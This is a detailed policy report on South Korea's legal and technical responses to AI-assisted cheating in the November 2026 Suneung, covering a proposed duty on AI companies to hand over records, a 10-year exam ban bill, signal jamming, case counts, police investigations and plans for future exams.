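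The government has also not kept to its own reply. 김동원 reported on 21 November that, after a meeting Han chaired the day before, the government planned to check all exam photographs uploaded during exam hours, with the AI companies' help. That search would identify suspects from their uploads, so the reassuring figure for the 111 device cases would not apply to it. Investigators could still use it safely if they treated each match as a reason to look for evidence from the exam room and accused nobody until they found some.

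## The case for a legal duty to cooperate

Investigators needed the companies' records, but on 17 November the government had only a promise to rely on for getting them. Lee ordered a law that evening. By 8 December a bill to punish test-takers more severely had passed its last committee in the National Assembly, but a duty on AI companies to cooperate was still only planned.

### Why a promise seemed too little

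The promise covered one Suneung, but Lee also wanted records for national qualification exams, which take place throughout the year. If the tax accountants' exam keeps its 2026 dates, its next first round will be in April 2027. Under a voluntary arrangement, the government would have to ask again before each exam, and a company that agreed in November could refuse in April.

Neither the government nor the companies published the terms of their cooperation. Without published terms, the government cannot show that a company has failed to meet them, and users cannot find out what might happen to their chats. A law would at least be public, and legislators would have to debate its wording.

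A company could also refuse, or agree and then take half a year to respond. Bae described no consequence for either. A delay could do as much damage as a refusal, because some services erase deleted chats within 30 days. A law could set a deadline for responding and require companies to preserve the records in the meantime.

Lee and his ministers don't seem to have made two further arguments for a law. First, it would bind services that have made no promises, and a student needs only one such service to cheat. Second, it could protect a company that wants to help, because a statutory duty would supply the legal basis that South Korea's privacy law requires for disclosing login records, whereas a minister's request might not.

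Some people in the industry accepted the need for some kind of rules. One person 최 interviewed said that nobody can stop the technology, so the rules and institutions where people use it have to keep pace. That is a much weaker position than endorsing a duty to hand over users' records.

### Lee's record-submission duty

Leaders of the government and the Democratic Party met at the National Assembly on 18 November, the morning after Lee's order. *당정, '수능 AI 부정행위' 대책 협의회* (박재하, 2026) listed party leader Kim Min-seok, floor leader Han Byeong-do, Prime Minister Han and education minister Choi Kyo-jin among those due to attend.

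Afterwards the government pledged to pursue the law. According to 라창현 (2026), *당정, 부정행위자 '대학 퇴학·재입학 제한' 법제화*, the law would require AI companies, whenever the government asked, to submit cases in which someone had unlawfully sought answers to exam questions.

Lee had spoken of big technology companies. "AI companies" is broader because it includes Korean services and perhaps small homework apps. The word "cases" is more ambiguous. It could mean the records of a suspect the government has named, which would make Bae's voluntary arrangement compulsory. It could also mean every matching upload, which would make Lee's full check compulsory.

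The reported statements include no deadline for answering, no penalty for refusing and no role for a court, and they don't specify which authority could make the request. The education ministry runs the Suneung, but other bodies run the qualification exams.

No draft or bill on the duty appears to have followed by 8 December. In a post on X on 22 November, Lee said he would begin by ordering a complete overhaul of the legal basis for technical measures to stop people filming exam papers and sending them out (quoted in 최기창, *李 "시험 부정행위, 끝까지 책임 묻겠다…할 수 있는 조치부터 시행"*, 2026). Two days later Han Byeong-do promised quick action on the exam ban, but he did not mention AI companies in the remarks reported in 라창현's *한병도 "'AI 커닝 방지' 고등교육법 개정안, 정기국회 내 처리"* (2026). A government-wide task force on cheating in state exams started work the same day and may produce a draft.

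### The 10-year exam ban

The penalty for test-takers grew quickly. According to The Korea Herald's *Ruling party leader says will push for 10-year exam ban* (2026), the government had planned to bar Suneung cheats for three years. On the morning of 17 November, Kim Min-seok proposed a ban of up to ten years, which he said would in effect shut them out permanently. Prime Minister Han announced a ten-year ban that afternoon, and the meeting on 18 November confirmed it.

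Participants in the same meeting agreed to pursue a law under which universities would expel students found to have cheated and restrict their readmission. They also agreed to consider Lee's reward.

조 (2026), in *수능 중대 부정행위 10년 응시 제한⋯교육위 소위 통과*, describes the bill that a subcommittee approved on 30 November. It has three levels of penalty:

- Photographing or sending questions or answers with an electronic device during the exam, or using one to get help with answers, including from AI, voids the exam and brings a 10-year ban. So do impersonating a test-taker and using leaked questions.
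- Merely having a communications device voids the exam and brings a one-year ban.
- Minor breaches, such as ignoring an invigilator's instructions, only void the exam.

The ten years start in the year after the exam, so someone who cheated in November 2026 could not take it again until November 2037. An 18-year-old would be 29 by then.

These levels make the companies' records more important. The authorities can void an exam if they find a phone, but to impose the longer ban under the bill, they need evidence of what the test-taker did with it. AI usage records could supply that evidence. They could also do more harm, because a mistaken match could get an innocent student banned for ten years. 김민지 (2026), in *12년 공부하고 잠재적 범죄자"⋯수험생·학부모 '늑장 대응' 분노[현장]* reported that after an opposition hearing on 23 November, a speaker who had sat the Suneung five times said some students feared that others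 would suspect or report them if their marks improved.

The bill would apply to the November 2026 exam, which had already taken place. Retroactive use of the ban was in dispute on the day Han announced it, according to *첨단기기에 '아날로그 대응'…실효성 의문* (고상민 and 오보람, 2026). Lee Hye-sook, an education ministry official, replied after the 18 November meeting that a clear statutory basis and a precise definition of who the ban covers would considerably reduce the constitutional risk. That addresses vagueness better than retroactivity, because anyone who cheated on 19 November did so when the legal penalty was a one-year ban, even though Han had announced a longer ban two days before.

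The subcommittee's text would also cover cheating in earlier exams, including the 2025 and 2026 Suneungs, if the authorities discovered it after 19 November 2026. This clause would lead the authorities to seek records from exams that the companies' promise did not cover.

The full Education Committee passed the bill on 2 December (오, 2026, *'수능 부정행위 시 10년간 응시 제한' 법안 국회 교육위 통과*). The subcommittee had left the retroactive clause for the Legislation and Judiciary Committee to check. That committee approved the bill on 8 December, leaving only the vote of the whole Assembly (나, 2026, *수능 중대 부정행위 '10년 응시 제한' 법안, 법사위 통과*). As 조 describes it, the bill places no duty on AI companies.

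### Park Jeong-hun's two bills

At his press conference on 18 November, Park, the opposition lawmaker who wanted AI services to block answers, announced amendments to two laws, including the Higher Education Act, which governs university admissions. 박윤호 describes the amendment to that act as making "cooperation with AI businesses" mandatory. The Korean phrase could mean that the companies must help or that the education authorities must seek their help. The second reading would fit Park's complaint that the government had failed to ask.

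Park's other demands suggest that he was mainly thinking of blocking answers during exam hours. Lee's proposed duty concerns records after the exam, so the two could coexist. But Park's proposal would require the companies to change how their services work, which they would probably resist more.

The second amendment, to the Radio Waves Act, would allow signal blocking in exam rooms. On exam day, Kim Jang-gyeom, another People Power Party lawmaker, introduced a bill with the same aim. Kim's version reportedly covers the Suneung and other national exams (배정원, 2026, *김장겸, AI 부정 방지 '국가시험 신뢰보호법' 발의*). Neither amendment needs an AI company's help, and Lee's post of 22 November suggested a similar approach, so signal blocking may be the easiest proposal for the parties to agree on.

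Signal blocking might also work against some uses of on-device AI, which a duty to submit records cannot address. A university student at the 23 November hearing worried that radio detectors would miss a device that ran AI without the internet. Kim Yong-dae, a professor of electrical engineering at the research university KAIST, pointed out that a button camera or tiny earpiece may still need a wireless link to the phone or tablet running the model. A jammer that covered Bluetooth could cut that link. It could also disconnect a diabetic test-taker's glucose monitor from its receiver, and if the jamming signal leaked into the street, it might prevent neighbours from making emergency calls.

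Both main parties also announced special acts on 17 November. The People Power Party's act would make cheating with electronic devices punishable by prison, with no option of a fine, and would penalise people who supply or broker the equipment, according to 김민지's *국힘 "AI 시험 '부정행위 특별법' 추진⋯여러 방안 검토중"* (2026). South Korean police can reach suppliers in the country much more easily than an AI company's head office in California.

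| Proposal | Who it would bind | What it would require or allow | When it would apply | Penalty | Stage by 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-submission duty (Lee and the government) | AI companies, including foreign ones | Submit cases of exam cheating on request | After national exams; no start date given | None stated | Pledged on 18 November; no bill reported |
| Higher Education Act amendment (Park) | AI companies, or possibly the education authorities | Cooperate, probably on blocking answers | Probably exam hours | None stated | Announced on 18 November; no introduction reported |
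| Radio Waves Act amendments (Park and Kim Jang-gyeom) | No company | Allow signal blocking in exam rooms | During exams | None stated | Kim's introduced on 19 November; Park's announced |
| Higher Education Act amendment (10-year ban) | Test-takers | Prohibits cheating, with three levels of penalty | From the November 2026 Suneung, and some earlier cases | Voided exam and a ban of up to 10 years | Through the Judiciary Committee; Assembly vote still to come |
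| Special act (People Power Party) | Test-takers, equipment suppliers and brokers | Prohibits cheating with devices and helping others to do it | National exams | Prison and a 10-year ban for cheats; unspecified for suppliers | Planned |

### Objections to compelling the companies

박은비 thought the success of the government's plan would depend on how far overseas head offices cooperated. A law would not remove that difficulty, because a company can ignore a Korean order as well as a request. South Korea's record of enforcing its rules against foreign technology companies is mixed. Its privacy regulator fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won in 2022, and a Seoul court upheld the fines in January 2025. But the communications regulator proposed fines against Google and Apple in 2023 under a law on app-store payments, and had still not imposed them two years later.

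These cases suggest that a duty could work, though slowly, against companies that earn money in South Korea. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, already requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, so the government could send an order to that representative. The act's maximum fine is only 30 million won, less than a third of the reward Lee proposed for a single informant. A duty to submit records would need a penalty large enough to make companies comply, perhaps a share of their Korean revenue.

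Chinese services would be harder to compel. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy regulator urged it to, and restored them about two months later. Such pressure can make a company change its privacy policy, but it would not override Chinese restrictions on giving data to foreign police.

Foreign law is an obstacle for the American companies too. 정호원 mentions only the legal procedures for obtaining personal data, but the two countries' laws could also conflict. American law probably forbids a company to hand over users' pictures and chats on demand. If a Korean law required it to, the company would have to break one of the two laws, and it would probably obey the country where it has its head office.

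The Assembly could avoid the conflict by passing a narrower law. In the invented case of the photograph at 09:10, the law could require the company to preserve the chat as soon as police named the account, then disclose the account holder's name, login times and IP address within a fixed number of days. Police would still need the treaty to get the picture, but the picture would still exist when the American warrant arrived. This is less than Lee asked for, but it would fix the most urgent weakness of the promise.

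A broad law might make pictures harder to get in the long run. The United States can sign a CLOUD Act agreement only with a country whose law protects privacy well. If South Korea let ministries demand people's chats without a court's approval, it would weaken its case for such an agreement.

The privacy objection comes from the industry. The source who complained to 최 about constant surveillance was talking about stopping cheats during an exam, but the objection applies equally to a duty to find every case afterwards. South Korea has a precedent for compulsory matching. Since December 2021, larger online services have had to compare videos that users post publicly with a state database of illegal sexual footage. That rule does not cover private chats, whereas a search for exam questions would include them.

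The Constitutional Court may also be a barrier. In 2018 it found fault with a rule that let investigators collect the records of everyone who had used a particular phone mast, because the rule did not sufficiently limit when they could do so. A search of everyone's AI uploads would face the same challenge. A duty limited to named accounts, with court approval required for anything beyond basic details, would meet most of the objection, but it would miss cheats whom nobody suspects.

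A legal duty to cooperate would carry a real risk of a trade dispute with the United States, though none of the Korean politicians or industry sources quoted in these reports raised it. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American technology companies. That November, in a joint fact sheet on its trade deal with the United States, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or put unnecessary barriers in their way. A law aimed only at "global big tech" would be easy to attack as discriminatory, particularly if LG and Naver could run similar services without the same duty.

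The wording used on 18 November is safer, because "AI companies" includes Korean ones. American police also compel American companies to hand over records, so the US government could hardly object in principle to companies answering a lawful request about one suspect. It would have more reason to object if South Korea demanded searches of all users and fined companies that refused.

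## What was found at the exam and in the weeks after

With no law in place, the government could rely only on the exam-room checks and the companies' promise. On 20 November the education ministry announced that the checks had found 111 cases of cheating involving smart or other electronic devices. In five of them, a test-taker had used the device during the exam. Investigators had not confirmed that anyone used AI.

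### The 111 cases

On the evening of the exam, the ministry first reported 98 cases of cheating with electronic devices. According to 고 (2026), in *교육부 "수능 전자기기 부정행위 총 111건 적발*, that count ran only to the end of the fourth period, and the final tally added 13 cases, for a total of 111. The fullest breakdown is in 김, 조 and 한 (2026), *수능 전자기기 부정행위 111건…106건 시험 무효·5건 형사처벌 촉각*.

| How the authorities found the device | Cases |
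|---|---|
| Emergency alert at 8:30 | 31 |
| Emergency alert at 14:21 | 11 |
| Emergency alert at 14:57 | 12 |
| Searches of belongings, Wi-Fi signals and other checks | 52 |
| Invigilators caught the test-taker using it | 5 |

The plan announced on 17 November included only the morning alert, and that evening Lee asked for more. The two afternoon alerts exposed another 23 devices, most of which had probably been off at 8:30.

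Many of the 106 cases in the first four rows look like what any strict search of half a million test-takers would find. Some phones rang in bags left in the corridor. One test-taker had AirPods in a pocket, and another used a phone at lunchtime. However, the ministry was still analysing the devices and had not classed all 106 cases as simple possession. An alert can't show whether a student forgot about the phone in their pocket or was waiting for a chance to use it. The exam is void either way, though under the current rules mere possession does not bar a student from the next one.

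The five cases of use were more serious. A test-taker in South Chungcheong Province used smart glasses, and one in Gyeonggi Province used a small camera with wireless earphones. In Seoul, someone photographed the questions with a phone. Two others, one in Seoul and one in Gyeonggi, used phones in the toilet, where they could probably ask only about questions they remembered.

None of this equipment proves that AI was involved. Test-takers could just as well use a camera and an earphone to get help with mathematics from a friend outside, and in 2004, long before chatbots could help, groups of Suneung test-takers sent each other answers by mobile phone. 정호원 wrote on the evening of 20 November that it was still unconfirmed whether the test-takers had used AI, and no later official figure seems to have settled the question.

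### Compared with the year before

A week later the ministry gave the National Assembly an updated count. As of 25 November, there were 112 cases of cheating with smart devices, up from 31 the previous year (박정민, 2026, *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건 적발...지난해보다 3.6배 늘어*). The ministry counted cases involving simpler electronic devices separately.

| Type of cheating | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
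| Smart devices | 31 | 112 |
| Other electronic devices | 53 | 51 |
| Writing answers after time was up | 102 | 127 |
| Breaches involving fourth-period answer sheets | 74 | 127 |
| Other, such as ignoring an invigilator | 19 | 57 |
| Total | 279 | 474 |

Smart-device cases rose 3.6-fold to 112, but stricter checks could explain nearly all of that. Cases of the three kinds of cheating that involve no device also rose, from 195 to 311, or about 60 per cent. AI gives candidates no new reason to commit offences such as writing after the bell, so the most likely cause is that more invigilators were watching more closely. If smart-device cases had risen by the same proportion, there would have been about 49. The emergency alerts, which the government had never used in a Suneung before, exposed another 54, bringing the total to 103 of the 112.

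This rough calculation assumes that nobody would have noticed the 54 devices without the alerts. It also leaves out the new Wi-Fi checks and the staff assigned to spot smart glasses, which would narrow the gap further. The small fall in other electronic devices fits the same explanation, since that category presumably covers things such as digital watches, which an alert cannot make ring.

The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that more people tried to cheat in 2026 than in 2025, though it can't show that fewer did. With only one earlier year to compare, the normal variation from year to year is unclear.

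### Police cases

The smart-glasses case moved fastest. On the morning after the exam, 정혁진 (2026) reported in *수능 시험장서 스마트안경 쓴 수험생, 경찰 입건…구속영장 신청도 검토* that police had opened a criminal case against the test-taker, who was in their twenties, for obstructing official duties by deception. Police were also looking for possible accomplices and considering an arrest warrant, according to the report. Less than an hour later, 오영균 (2026) reported in *경찰, 천안 '스마트안경' 수험생 조사 마쳐…"구속영장 검토 없어* that police had questioned the test-taker on exam day and were not considering a warrant. The second report is more reliable about the warrant because its headline quotes the denial.

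Two days before the exam, the Prosecution Service told its offices to seek a formal trial, as a rule, for anyone who tried to cheat with generative AI, smart glasses or miniature cameras and earphones. 박정민's *공소청 "수능 '스마트기기' 이용 부정행위 정식재판 원칙* (2026) adds that this included first offenders and people whom invigilators stopped before the exam ended. For organised cheating, or cheating that affected a result, prosecutors would consider arrest warrants and ask for prison sentences.

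By 23 November police were investigating four cases that exam sites had reported by emergency call, and checking 19 online posts in which people confessed to cheating or said they would cheat (안, 2026, *경찰, 수능 스마트기기 부정행위 4건 본격 수사*). The ministry counted five cases of use. The police figure includes only cases reported by emergency call, so the fifth may have reached the police in some other way, or not at all.

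By 8 December, there seem to have been no reports of police referring a test-taker from this Suneung to prosecutors, but that day they referred a man suspected of cheating in a different university entrance exam. Lee had written on 22 November that worries about AI cheating were spreading to university essay exams and school tests. A week later, police caught the man, who is in his twenties, at Hanyang University's essay exam. According to The Korea Herald's *Police refer test-taker suspected of AI-assisted cheating to prosecution* (2026), they suspect him of using AI and banned devices, including a miniature camera. He also reportedly confessed to cheating in the entrance exams of two other universities.

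This is stronger evidence of AI cheating in university admissions than anything known from the Suneung. None of it came from an AI company's records, as far as the report shows. The companies had promised help only with the Suneung, and police had the man, his alleged equipment and a confession.

### The search for cheats whom nobody caught

On 20 November Lee told his senior aides that some people had cheated in the Suneung despite three alerts, and ordered the authorities to work with AI companies to track down further suspects. He also wanted past exams investigated. "Do not skimp on administrative resources or funding," he said (Yi, 2026, *President calls for sweeping overhaul of national testing system*).

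The same day, Prime Minister Han chaired the first meeting of a task force on Suneung cheating. She promised to find cases that had gone undetected at the test sites, starting with the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals that invigilators had recorded.

One of the 52 cases found by other checks shows why the recordings may be hard to use. Invigilators noticed a strong Wi-Fi signal during the exam and followed it to a bag in the corridor. If they had only recorded the signal, an analyst reading it a week later could easily have mistaken it for a phone hidden in the room, with no way to open the bag and check.

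The government had not published any results of the signal analysis by 8 December. There also appear to have been no reports by then that an AI company had handed over records from the exam, refused to, or found an exam question among its users' uploads. The science ministry declined on 20 November to add to its earlier announcements and doesn't seem to have said more about the records since.

Three weeks without news is weak evidence that the tracing failed. Police rarely announce which records they have requested, and a formal request to the United States takes months. Because there are only a handful of known suspects, investigators might also find what they need on the suspects' phones.

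The silence about uploads is a little more informative, because a large number of matches would have supported Lee's warning that cheats would be caught. The simplest explanation is that no company had finished such a search. The total may also have been embarrassingly low, or officials may have been withholding it while police investigated.

### The previous year's exam

The government extended its inquiry to the November 2025 Suneung on 22 November, 손지혜 reported. By the next day it was clear that much of the evidence was gone. Three regional education offices told the lawmaker Jeong Sung-guk that schools in their areas had already destroyed question papers from that exam, according to 채석원 (2026), in *지난해 수능 시험지, 이미 절반 넘게... 황당한 소식이 전해졌다*. One of the three offices covers Gyeonggi, the country's most populous province. An official at one office said 60 to 70 per cent of the papers had been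 destroyed.

That estimate is one official's impression of one region, and the offices were still asking schools what they had destroyed and when. Schools had to keep the papers for a year, which ended on 13 November 2026, two days before the tax accountant confessed. The ministry did not ask for the papers to be kept longer until 18 November, so a school that shredded them in the five days between had broken no rule. Han repeated the request on exam day.

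The exam institute said it would preserve the machine-read answer sheets, which show the options each test-taker chose but not their working. For most people who sat the 2025 exam in the affected schools, investigators will probably have to rely on those answers, tip-offs and any records the AI companies still have.

One set of papers did survive, that of the law school test-taker with the perfect score. Police asked the Seoul education office on exam day to preserve them. They also planned to check the test-taker's communications records and which smart devices the person had owned or bought around the time of the Suneung and the law school test. The test-taker had died by that afternoon, and did not appear for the public demonstration they had offered to give that day. Police have continued the inquiry and may still establish what happened, but the test-taker can no longer answer the accusation,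 which nobody has shown to be true.

### Plans for the next exam

Lee said on 20 November that conventional methods no longer seemed enough against AI and advanced devices. But much of the plan for 2027 is a more thorough conventional search. The education ministry wants metal detectors at the entrance to each test site and plans to develop radio-wave detectors for use inside. 박정민 reports that the ministry expects this equipment to need about 40 billion won in extra funding. That is roughly 30 million won ($23,000) for each of this year's 1,312 sites.

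Officials will probably stop using the emergency alerts. 김민정 reported on 2 December that they were leaning against using them again, after criticism that the top grade of alert is meant for threats to life. Each alert also reaches everyone nearby with a phone, including people asleep after a night shift. The alerts revealed about half of the devices in the 111 cases, but metal detectors could more than make up for losing them, because they also find phones that are switched off. If the detectors don't make up for the loss, the number of detected cases could fall in 2027 without any fall in cheating.

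On 25 November Bae said his ministry was studying radio detection, watermarks on exam papers, software that recognises suspicious behaviour on CCTV, and the blocking of Wi-Fi and other signals (송, 2026, *배경훈 '워터마크·CCTV·재밍…국가시험 AI 커닝 방지기술 전방위 검토'*). Eight days earlier he had called blocking the airwaves technically impossible. He now said that jammers would be hard to run for a long time, but that his ministry was looking at a lower-powered version. Lower power would disturb fewer neighbours but make it harder to cover every corner of a classroom, and the ministry would still have to show that the signal was safe and change the law.

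CCTV software might detect someone repeatedly touching their glasses. It would probably have been less effective against the tax accountant, whose camera was in a correction-tape dispenser, because using correction tape is normal in an exam.

Officials are also considering replacing part of the multiple-choice testing for certain professional qualifications and public-sector jobs with practical assessments, in which an employer or a qualified practitioner watches the candidate work. A hidden earpiece is much less useful in that setting, but the result depends more on the assessor's judgment. Practical assessments would also be very hard to use for an exam as large as the Suneung.

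A watermark could prompt an AI model to refuse to answer, or it could use a pattern invisible to people to interfere with how the model reads the image. Models process images in different ways, so a pattern that disrupts one may not affect another. The watermark must also leave the page easy to read for every test-taker, including those with poor eyesight. The government is considering a trial in next year's mock exams. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, since companies are likely to release new models between the mock exams and November.

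If the companies agreed to make their AI refuse questions that carry a certain mark, they would only need to know what the mark looks like, so the exam authority could keep the questions secret. Students could still use AI for ordinary practice questions, which would not carry the mark. A cheat could get around the mark by typing out the question, or by cropping the photograph if the mark did not cover the whole page. The companies would also have to stop refusing marked questions after the exam, or students could not get AI help reviewing their mistakes.

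AI companies may also be involved more directly. According to 김민정, one idea is for them to limit answers to certain kinds of question during exam hours. Kang and Park had demanded something close to this in November, and Bae had said it would not be easy. The science ministry is asking global AI companies and Korean carriers for cooperation. Bae said on 25 November that the big technology companies shared the government's concern and that the two sides were discussing it. This does not contradict the promise of 17 November, because he was speaking mainly about future exams, but it shows that the companies had not yet agreed to limit anything. An education ministry official said that nothing had been decided about the plans for the exam papers.
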